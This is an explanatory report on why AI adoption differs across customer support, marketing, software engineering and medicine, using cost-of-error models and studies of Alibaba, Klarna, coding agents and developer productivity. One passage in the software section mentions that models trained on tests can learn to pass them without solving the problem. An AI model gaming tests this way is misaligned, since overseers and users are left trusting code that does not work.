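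Workers may also just need more time. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to early 2026, and the last round of the survey was in May. Workers also take time to learn. Among people who use AI at work, those who had already used it six months earlier now use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, in jobs where the average worker does 4.7 tasks. If time explains the errors, receptionists and bank tellers should catch up with their predicted rates without changes to their pay, duties or rules. If they stay far behind as the models keep improving, something else is holding them back.

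### Why employment is a different test

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. That year the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

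The number of radiologists shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it is weak evidence of how well AI reads scans or how many hospitals use it. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, which rules and liability still largely reserve for them. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may order more scans. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that a technology that makes workers more productive can raise or lower employment, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

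*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August) is the payroll study people cite most often as evidence of lost jobs. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and sorts their occupations by Eloundou's middle score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. It grew because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

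Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises that last objection. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects on employment in Denmark were below 1%. Even if AI did cause the American decline, the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not show which firms adopted AI, because it classifies jobs by what AI could do in them.

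Dominski and colleagues find a similar decline in the US government's monthly labour survey. Most of it comes from office and administrative jobs, especially customer service, and very little from software and other technical work, where AI's abilities advanced the most and workers use it heavily. Customer service representatives are among those who use AI much less than their exposure score predicts. These findings are compatible if companies use AI agents to answer customers directly and then hire fewer people. A survey of the remaining representatives' own AI use would miss this automation.

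## Cheap mistakes and easy checking in customer support and marketing

Customer support and marketing consist largely of writing, so AI's capability alone would lead us to expect early adoption there. But capability doesn't explain why a hospital would hesitate over text that an online shop would send out unread. The second explanation, that organisations first give AI work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, accounts for this difference.

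Tasks often meet only one of these two conditions, error tolerance and verifiability. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight has low error tolerance, because a misplaced decimal point can kill, but a nurse with a calculator can check the answer in seconds. A shampoo slogan is hard to verify, because nobody can tell by reading it whether it will sell more shampoo than the alternative, but a dull one only loses the company some sales.

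### When it pays to use AI

Suppose an organisation wants the lowest average cost per task and counts mistakes as a cost. It should then use AI when

c + v + e(1 − d)L < w + hL

The left side is the cost of giving the task to AI. Here c is the cost of running the AI, v is the cost of checking its output, e is the share of outputs that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from each error that gets through. On the right side, w is the cost of a person's work and h is how often the person makes an error that gets through. A task has high error tolerance when L is small, and high verifiability when v is small and d is close to 1. A more capable model lowers e.

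The table applies the rule to three invented cases. It leaves out the cost of redoing work after the check catches an error.

| | Support reply | Tested code | Treatment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cost (c) | $0.10 | $2 | $0.10 |
| Checking cost (v) | None | $5 | $45 |
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Share of AI errors caught (d) | None | 90% | 50% |
| Loss per missed error (L) | $20 | $500 | $50,000 |
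| Human cost (w) | $5 | $100 | $50 |
| Human error rate (h) | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Total with AI | 0.10 + 0.05 × 20 = $1.10 | 2 + 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = $17 | 0.10 + 45 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 50,000 = $545.10 |
| Total with a person | 5 + 0.02 × 20 = $5.40 | 100 + 0.05 × 500 = $125 | 50 + 0.01 × 50,000 = $550 |

Nobody checks the support reply. The AI makes more than twice as many mistakes as the employee but costs about a fifth as much. The employee is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than about $163.

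In the code case, a mistake is much more expensive and the AI makes one in every five attempts, but automatic tests and a short review catch nine out of ten mistakes. These checks therefore reject 18% of the AI's attempts. If a programmer redid each of those for $100, the average cost would rise from $17 to $35, still far below $125.

For the treatment decision, using AI costs almost as much as using the doctor alone. The AI is wrong twice as often as the doctor, but the check catches half of its errors, so either way one decision in a hundred ends in an uncaught error, at an average cost of $500 per decision. AI saves only $4.90, because checking takes the doctor almost as long as deciding. If the check caught 49% of the errors, the doctor alone would be cheaper. No hospital knows its catch rate that precisely, and malpractice claims make L uncertain too, so a cautious hospital could reasonably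 wait.

For the hospital, raising the share of errors the check catches from 50% to 90% saves $400 per decision, while cutting the cost of the check from $45 to $5 saves $40. A better model that halves the AI's error rate saves $250. This makes the first two explanations hard to separate by timing alone, because hospitals may adopt AI faster after a better model comes out even if the cost of mistakes was what held them back.

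### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on a similar comparison. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They give each task two costs. The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either one grows. The cost to verify is

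expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The delay can range from almost nothing to years. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds. An investment in a young company may take years to succeed or fail, and the person who approved it is responsible throughout for any undiscovered mistake. Catalini and colleagues count this period of responsibility as part of the cost of verification, even if the person spent only an hour on the decision.

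Experience lowers the cost of verification because experts can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts are also expensive. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

Combining the two costs gives four zones. The names in the table come from the paper and the examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
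|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Explaining how to reset a password |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a 20-year investment plan |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking tap |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Winning the trust of a wary business partner |

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI became popular early for chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the output in seconds. This explanation fits the order in which uses of AI became popular, but the researchers wrote it after seeing that order.

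They do not expect firms to stay out of the Runaway Risk Zone. A firm under competitive pressure may find it "privately rational" to deploy AI without checking, because it keeps the savings while much of the damage appears later or falls on someone else. They argue that checking with a second AI can give false confidence, because systems with the same blind spots miss the same mistakes. In the simpler rule, the firm's own L is too small and its estimate of d is too high. When AI's work is hard to check, adoption can therefore be slow where the firm bears the losses from its mistakes, but fast and careless where it doesn't.

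The claim that human checking will be the bottleneck follows partly from the paper's definitions. Once a check can run automatically, as a test of code does, Catalini and colleagues count it as machine work rather than human verification, so the checks left to humans are slow almost by definition. The speed of adoption depends heavily on how quickly people can automate those slow checks, which the definitions don't determine.

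### Customer support

Much of customer support consists of answering the same questions repeatedly. When an answer is wrong, the company usually has to give a refund or talk to the customer again. Customers whose problems remain often come back, which gives the company a free but imperfect way to find mistakes.

The Chinese company Alibaba tested how well this works on Taobao, its main shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that talked to customers itself, while the other 345 handled every chat on their own. The agent received only standard problems, which made up less than 10% of Alibaba's chats at the time and 5.8% of those in the experiment.

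On these eligible chats, the workers with the agent finished 16.8% faster than those without it, but customers rated the service 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers in both groups were about equally likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem within seven days. Because so few chats were eligible, the time saved across all chats was only 3.2%, and ratings did not change significantly.

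The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. A worker took over the rest, either because monitoring software raised an alarm or because the worker chose to. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 points lower | No significant change |
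| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.928 points lower | 6 percentage points more |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.524 points lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |

Checking worked well for technical problems, though it took some extra time. It worked badly for frustrated customers, because the software tended to flag the problem late in the conversation, when they were already annoyed. The workers who took over these chats also made less effort, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. The single catch rate in the rule above is therefore a simplification, because how reliably and how early a check catches an error depends on the kind of error.

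The chats that the agent finished alone are the hardest to judge, because customers rated them lower but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's manner and that its solutions were as good as a person's. The agent did as well as Alibaba's workers in a fraction of the time if only unsolved problems count as errors, but considerably worse if dissatisfied customers count too. Both measures are rough, since only 17% of chats received a rating and 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact. Despite the lower ratings, Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

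The workers with the agent also did slightly better on the chats it couldn't take. They finished these 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.091 points higher, apparently because they switched between customers less often.

In another experiment at Alibaba, reported in Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI in Action*, workers stayed in charge of every message. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the worker could use, change or ignore. Chats became faster and ratings rose, whereas ratings had fallen when the agent talked to customers itself. Repeat contacts again did not change significantly on average. But the best fifth of workers had lower ratings and more repeat contacts with the assistant. Ni and colleagues attribute this to disrupted routines, since these workers spent more time away from the chat in question. Even easy human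 checking has drawbacks that a simple v leaves out.

### Klarna and the call centres

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, gave AI a far larger share of its support work than Alibaba did. In early 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time employees, according to Fortune (2024). Klarna expected the chatbot to improve its finances by $40 million. It later put the savings for 2024 at $39 million in its filing to sell shares to the public, The Information reported.

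In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents, for a pilot, and still did not replace employees who left, though *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes the change as an apparent turnaround.

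The chatbot seems to have answered cautiously. Ivanova quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested it in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation and soon passed him on to a person. A chatbot this limited makes few mistakes, but it leaves the hard questions to staff, and Klarna had fewer staff to answer them.

By November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025). Customer service and operations costs still rose 19% in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier to $50 million. Active users rose 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. These costs cover more than support, so their growth doesn't show whether the claimed savings are real.

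Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and trouble with complicated questions. Both can be true, since most questions are simple and repetitive, and an average satisfaction score would mostly reflect those.

Klarna is probably far from typical. If AI had taken over two thirds of support work everywhere and demand had stayed the same, call centres would have lost most of their workers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that they have lost 5.3% since the peak in December 2023. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. It had not fallen year on year in any of the 62 earlier quarters, which go back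 to 2009.

Call centre employment began to decline in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, it used to grow in step with other office work, but after the release of ChatGPT it stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing. This makes a general downturn an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out others, such as better self-service websites.

The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call centre work, has added jobs despite the spread of AI. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that the country's contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. That figure includes office work besides customer support. Companies in rich countries may also have moved some jobs to the Philippines while automating others, so employment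 there could have grown even if the world total shrank. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI. As with radiologists, the number of jobs is only an indirect measure of how much AI an industry uses.

### Marketing

American firms use AI more often in sales and marketing than in any other business function. A plausible reason is that mistakes there do little harm. A weak product description or email loses a few sales at most, and the company can replace it the next day. A person usually stays involved as well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that two thirds of the firms that use AI, in any function, use it only to help people with their tasks.

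Marketing text is only partly verifiable. An editor can spot a wrong price or a clumsy sentence in seconds, but can't tell whether the text will sell. To find out, companies show different versions to randomly chosen visitors and compare sales. If 2% of an online shop's visitors buy something, reliably detecting an increase to 2.2% takes roughly 80,000 visitors per version, by the usual rule of thumb. A large retailer may get that many in a day, while a small shop might need years. Small firms that use AI for marketing therefore rely mainly on error tolerance.

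One of the largest experiments on AI in sales ran from May to September 2026. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no AI agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent based on a leading general-purpose model. Some sites also had human sales staff. Visitors offered Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue on average than visitors to the same sites offered no agent. The margin of error was about five percentage points either way, which is still wide despite the large number of visitors.

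On the 20 websites with human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. Returns, complaints and unsupported claims about products stayed within limits Tannenbaum had set in advance.

Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, and that company had an interest in the result. The comparison with human staff is also less reliable than the one with no agent, because it counts only visitors who started a chat. If hesitant buyers avoid chatting with an AI, the visitors who do chat with it were already more likely to buy, which makes the agent look more effective than it is.

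Two older experiments that Tannenbaum summarises partly support the Javo result. Fang and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot for questions before purchase raised sales on a large retail platform by 16.3% compared with offering no service. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that chatbots offering loan renewals sold as well as proficient employees when customers did not know they were talking to a machine, but telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo introduced itself as an AI and still matched human staff. Customers may have become used to chatbots since the loan experiment, though a loan is also a different purchase from perfume.

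These experiments concern sales conversations, which are only part of marketing, so they provide little evidence on whether advertisements or newsletters written by AI sell more than those written by people.

A filter checked every price, discount and policy statement from Javo against the shop's own data before the customer saw it. On financial advisers' websites, the agent could explain services and book appointments but could not recommend investments. On beauty and food sites, it could make only the health claims already in the product information. The same model ran on all the sites, so it had less freedom on some because mistakes there had worse consequences, not because it was less capable. Some of those consequences came from the law on financial advice and health claims.

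### Who pays for the mistakes

The rule describes what is cheapest for the organisation, and L includes only the part of the loss that the organisation bears. If a customer spends an hour correcting a wrong bill, the company's accounts don't record that lost hour. Companies may have adopted AI early in customer support partly because customers absorb so many of the mistakes. If so, the company can accept a much higher error rate than would be acceptable if customers' losses were also counted.

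However, companies cannot always leave the loss with the customer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy page did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

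*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The case does not show that a language model made the mistake, because the conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT's release and the airline did not explain how its chatbot worked. However, the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to a language model.

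A loss of that size would reverse the decision in the invented support case. With L at $650 and the other figures unchanged, the AI costs 0.10 + 0.05 × 650 = $32.60 per reply and the employee 5 + 0.02 × 650 = $18. But that assumes the company compensates everyone it misleads. Moffatt spent months exchanging emails with the airline and then brought a claim without a lawyer, which many people would not do for $650. If only one in twenty misled customers were paid, the company's average loss per mistake would be $32.50. The AI would then cost the company about $1.73 per reply and the employee $5.65, and customers would bear the rest of the loss.

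Liability can also lead a company to check its AI's answers more instead of using less AI. The correct policy was on Air Canada's website, and a filter like Javo's could have compared the chatbot's answer with that policy before the customer saw the answer. For questions about prices and refunds, such a check costs very little per conversation.

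## Software engineering, the fastest adopter

Software developers can run a program to see whether it works, so checking their work costs less than in most professions. By the cost rule from customer support, software would be among the fastest adopters even if language models wrote code no better than they write other text. The capability explanation and the other three also predict this, so differences within the industry are more informative than its overall lead.

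### From a line of code to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how developers usually work. Suppose an online shop wants its website to accept discount codes. A developer writes the instructions as plain text in a separate copy of the shop's code, called a branch, so that unfinished work doesn't disrupt colleagues. In many programming languages, a compiler then rejects text that breaks the language's rules. Tests, which are short programs, compare the code's results with known answers. One test might confirm that a $100 order with a 20% discount costs $80.

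The developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. After finishing the task, the developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to inspect the changes and merge them into the main version. The team periodically packages the main version as a numbered release for people to use.

| Step | What can catch a mistake | How to undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Compiler, tests | Edit the text |
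| Commit | Tests | Reverse the commit |
| Pull request | A colleague's review | Close it without merging |
| Release | Crash reports, complaints from users | Go back to the previous version |

Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, stores every commit, so a team can reverse a bad change months later. Reversing it restores the code, but does not recover customers' orders that the faulty version deleted or make their exposed addresses private again.

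A coding agent uses the same tools as a developer. It edits files, runs the compiler and tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Some agents then open a pull request.

### How much code agents write

Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming software, asked more than 15,000 professional developers how they had produced their code in the previous month. According to *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, about 47% of the code was written entirely by AI agents. Developers wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% with none. The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaled down to a total of 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

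Few developers track how much of their code agents write, so the answers are rough guesses. Agents also tend to write longer code than people do, which makes their share of the code larger than their share of the work. Developers varied widely around the average. About 22% had agents write more than 80% of their code, and the proportion was roughly twice as high in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe.

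Agents also leave traces that researchers can count without a survey. For example, they may sign a commit as co-author or read their instructions from a file with a standard name. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had used agents by February 2026. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), estimated that the share had risen to 26% to 33% for these older projects by early April, and was 72% to 76% for about 12,800 projects created since the end of August 2025.

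A single trace is enough to count a project as an adopter, so these rates don't measure how much each project used AI. Among projects that contained files for an agent, AI had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones.

The figure for new projects is probably too high for new software in general. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, a size that new projects can reach more easily within a few months if they use agents. Many of the new projects were themselves tools for AI agents. Developers can also switch off the traces that agents leave, which pushes the figure down. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, warns that the data are partial and that the traces change quickly as the tools change.

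Agent use was still light in mid-2025. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects that had received pull requests from agents between May and July 2025. The median project received only one or two such pull requests in those three months, and usually a single person oversaw the agent's work.

### Which explanation each advantage supports

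Software has several advantages at once, and they belong to different explanations.

| Feature of software work | Explanation it belongs to |
|---|---|
| Code is text, and the public can read huge amounts of it | Capability |
| AI companies can use tests to train models | Capability |
| Developers can use tests to check a model's work | Cost of mistakes and of checking (verifiability) |
| Git makes most changes reversible | Cost of mistakes and of checking (error tolerance) |
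| Most programmers need no licence to practise | Rules and liability |
| The work is already in digital files that an agent can edit | Data and equipment |
| AI companies are their own first customers | Business models |
| Developers often choose their own tools | None exactly; business models come closest |

The large supply of public code can explain at most part of why AI is more capable in software engineering than in other fields. GitHub alone hosts 395 million public projects, which gave AI companies a very large number of examples, but language models also learned from vast amounts of public legal and medical text.

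Tests also make code well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely in future. A computer can run the tests in seconds to check whether an attempt succeeded, and repeat this for millions of attempts without a human grader. Most other text, such as a business strategy, has no comparable check. Tests are imperfect, since a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. For example, a program that always returns "$80" would pass the discount test above.

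Easy checking makes developers more willing to use a model, and it also helps AI companies build a better one. This makes it hard to tell how much of software's fast adoption came from capable models and how much from easy checking. Sectors whose work is hard to check lack both advantages, and improvements in general-purpose models may reach them later than they reach software.

In late 2025, however, the models improved while most other conditions stayed the same. Git worked as before, and programmers still needed no licence. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release in 2025. The increase in their commits shrank at first, levelled off, and then grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Developers who had adopted an earlier tool in 2022, and whose model did not improve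 during the study, showed no such late increase. This is good evidence that capability affects how much developers get out of AI, but weaker evidence on why software was ahead of law or medicine, since those professions could buy the better models too.

AI companies have an unusually direct reason to use their own products, because faster programming helps them sell more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request. On 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor merged more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would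 have built less or built it differently. The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents only two of 101 days.

The effect of developers' freedom to choose their tools is harder to judge. A salaried programmer who finishes early loses no fees, unlike a lawyer who bills by the hour, and so has little reason to refuse a faster tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied how Copilot CLI, an agent made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, spread among Microsoft's engineers in early 2026. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager already used it, the odds that another would try it in a given week were about three times as high as when none did. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less. This may be because engineers copied one another or because similar people work together.

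Microsoft still decided who could use Claude Code, and shortly after the study period it announced that it would end most engineers' licences.

### Differences within software

Developers who mainly use TypeScript, JavaScript or Go told JetBrains that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code. Python and Java developers reported 48% to 51%. C and C++ developers relied on agents least and wrote 38% of their code by hand, compared with 27% for all developers.

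All these languages are text, Git tracks them equally well and nobody needs a licence to use them, so the gap must have another cause. It might be that mistakes are harder to find and fix in some languages than in others. Developers use TypeScript largely for websites, where they can see the result in a browser at once and replace a faulty page within minutes. C and C++ are common in operating systems and in the electronics of machines. C and C++ programs can corrupt their own memory without any immediate sign of trouble, and testing them may require the physical device.

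Compiler strictness doesn't seem to determine how much developers use agents. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with extra automatic checks, yet developers in the two languages report similar use. The figures by language fit an explanation based on checking, but they don't rule out others. Models may also be worse at C and C++, and projects in those languages are often old.

Newer projects are clearly more likely to use AI. In the older GitHub sample, 29% of the youngest tenth of projects contained files for AI agents, compared with 11% of the oldest tenth. Larger projects were also more likely to have such files, so a big body of code is apparently not an obstacle in itself. Old projects may use AI less because they depend on knowledge that their developers never wrote down, which would be a software version of the data explanation, or because their developers have settled habits.

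Safety-certified software is in principle a sharper comparison, because a programmer may use the same language and the same AI model for a game and for an aircraft. Aircraft software generally has to meet the DO-178C standard, while cars have ISO 26262 and medical devices have IEC 62304. For the most critical aircraft software, the manufacturer must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that verify it, and someone other than the author must check much of this. The standards don't forbid AI-written code, but the manufacturer still has to supply the evidence they require. A faulty release is also much harder to replace in a pacemaker than on a website.

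As an invented example, suppose writing code takes 40 of every 100 working hours on an ordinary app and 10 of every 100 on a flight control program. An agent that halves the writing time saves 20 hours on the app and 5 on the flight controls. The model is equally capable in both cases, but rules and checking take up more of the work on the flight controls. JetBrains' breakdown by language, region and experience does not show how far certified software lags. Certified software may explain some of the gap for C and C++, because manufacturers use both languages heavily in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

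### Do developers get more done?

Heavy use does not prove that a tool saves time. The most widely repeated early figure was that developers worked 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested the next lines of code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, that figure came from a single exercise in which 95 developers built a simple web server. A later field experiment at three organisations found a gain of about 26%.

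A trial run from February to June 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers down (METR, 2026). Sixteen developers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

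That result comes from tests of early 2025 tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect.

The true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI helped, and began to redesign the study.

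When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making attractive but unnecessary charts. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

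At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from 15% to 34%. The increase showed no clear sign of fading within four months. Pull requests range from trivial to large, however, so 24% more of them may not mean 24% more work. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

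The studies are hard to combine because they measure so many different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output at each step from writing code to releasing it, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A comparison with developers from the same date would have been unreliable because many of them might have been using AI privately. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed the same trend.

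The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | Not measured |

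Adding up the rows gives the study's main result, an increase of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the total for commits includes autonomous agents. Without the agents, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

Developers may also start more projects when they adopt a new tool, whatever the tool does. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular program that contains no AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so this effect could account for only a small part of the increase with agents. The figures for releases are less certain because they cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adoption, and because a new release may take longer than 30 weeks.

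Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, steps that limit the whole process because AI does not speed them up. If an agent writes ten times as many changes but the team can review only a few more than before, most of the changes wait. The severity of the problem depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Above one, enough of one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another.

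With that elasticity, total output after one step grows by the factor

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the earlier step, and θ is the weight of that output. At the start, a weight of 0.5 means that 1% more AI output or 1% more human work would raise the total by 0.5%. Human work stays fixed.

| AI output | Total output with equal weights | Total output with an AI weight of 0.75 |
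|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.21 times | 1.43 times |
| Grows tenfold | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| Grows without limit | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |

As A grows without limit, A⁻³ falls to zero and, with equal weights, the total approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Unlimited AI output therefore raises the total by only 26%, and doubling AI output achieves most of that gain.

A weight of 0.75 fits the data best and allows a larger gain at any one step. But in the model, code passes through five steps before release, and the gain shrinks at each. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code gives about 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues observed. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9% in the model.

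The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit autocomplete's effects at five later steps, and assumed that both were the same at every step. The formula also holds people's effort fixed, but a developer who saves a day of writing code can use it for reviews. The limit applies only while the later steps depend on people. Interactive agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines, probably because they also help with the later steps. If AI takes over most of the reviewing, the work that people still have to do will become the limit.

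Some of that remaining work comes after release. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Ratings are a rough measure of use, yet the total number that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be worse than the older ones, or users may not have found them yet, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

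## Rules, licences and liability in diagnosis and treatment

According to the third explanation, the law slows the spread of AI in medicine. Licensing laws reserve diagnosis and prescribing for trained people, and device laws keep diagnostic products off the market until a regulator clears them. Malpractice law makes doctors and hospitals pay when careless treatment harms a patient. A software company can let an agent rewrite its website right away, but a clinic that wants AI to read eye scans or choose a drug first has to find out whether the law allows it and who pays if the AI is wrong.

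People who accept this explanation disagree about whether the rules do any good. An opinion piece in City Journal argues that many of them are needless barriers because the benefits of medical AI appear to far outweigh the risks. It objects to a Californian bill that would impose annual audits on AI developers, and suggests that regulation may explain why the European Union trails the United States and China in AI patent applications. Patents are weak evidence of adoption, since they measure invention and hospitals can buy AI invented elsewhere.

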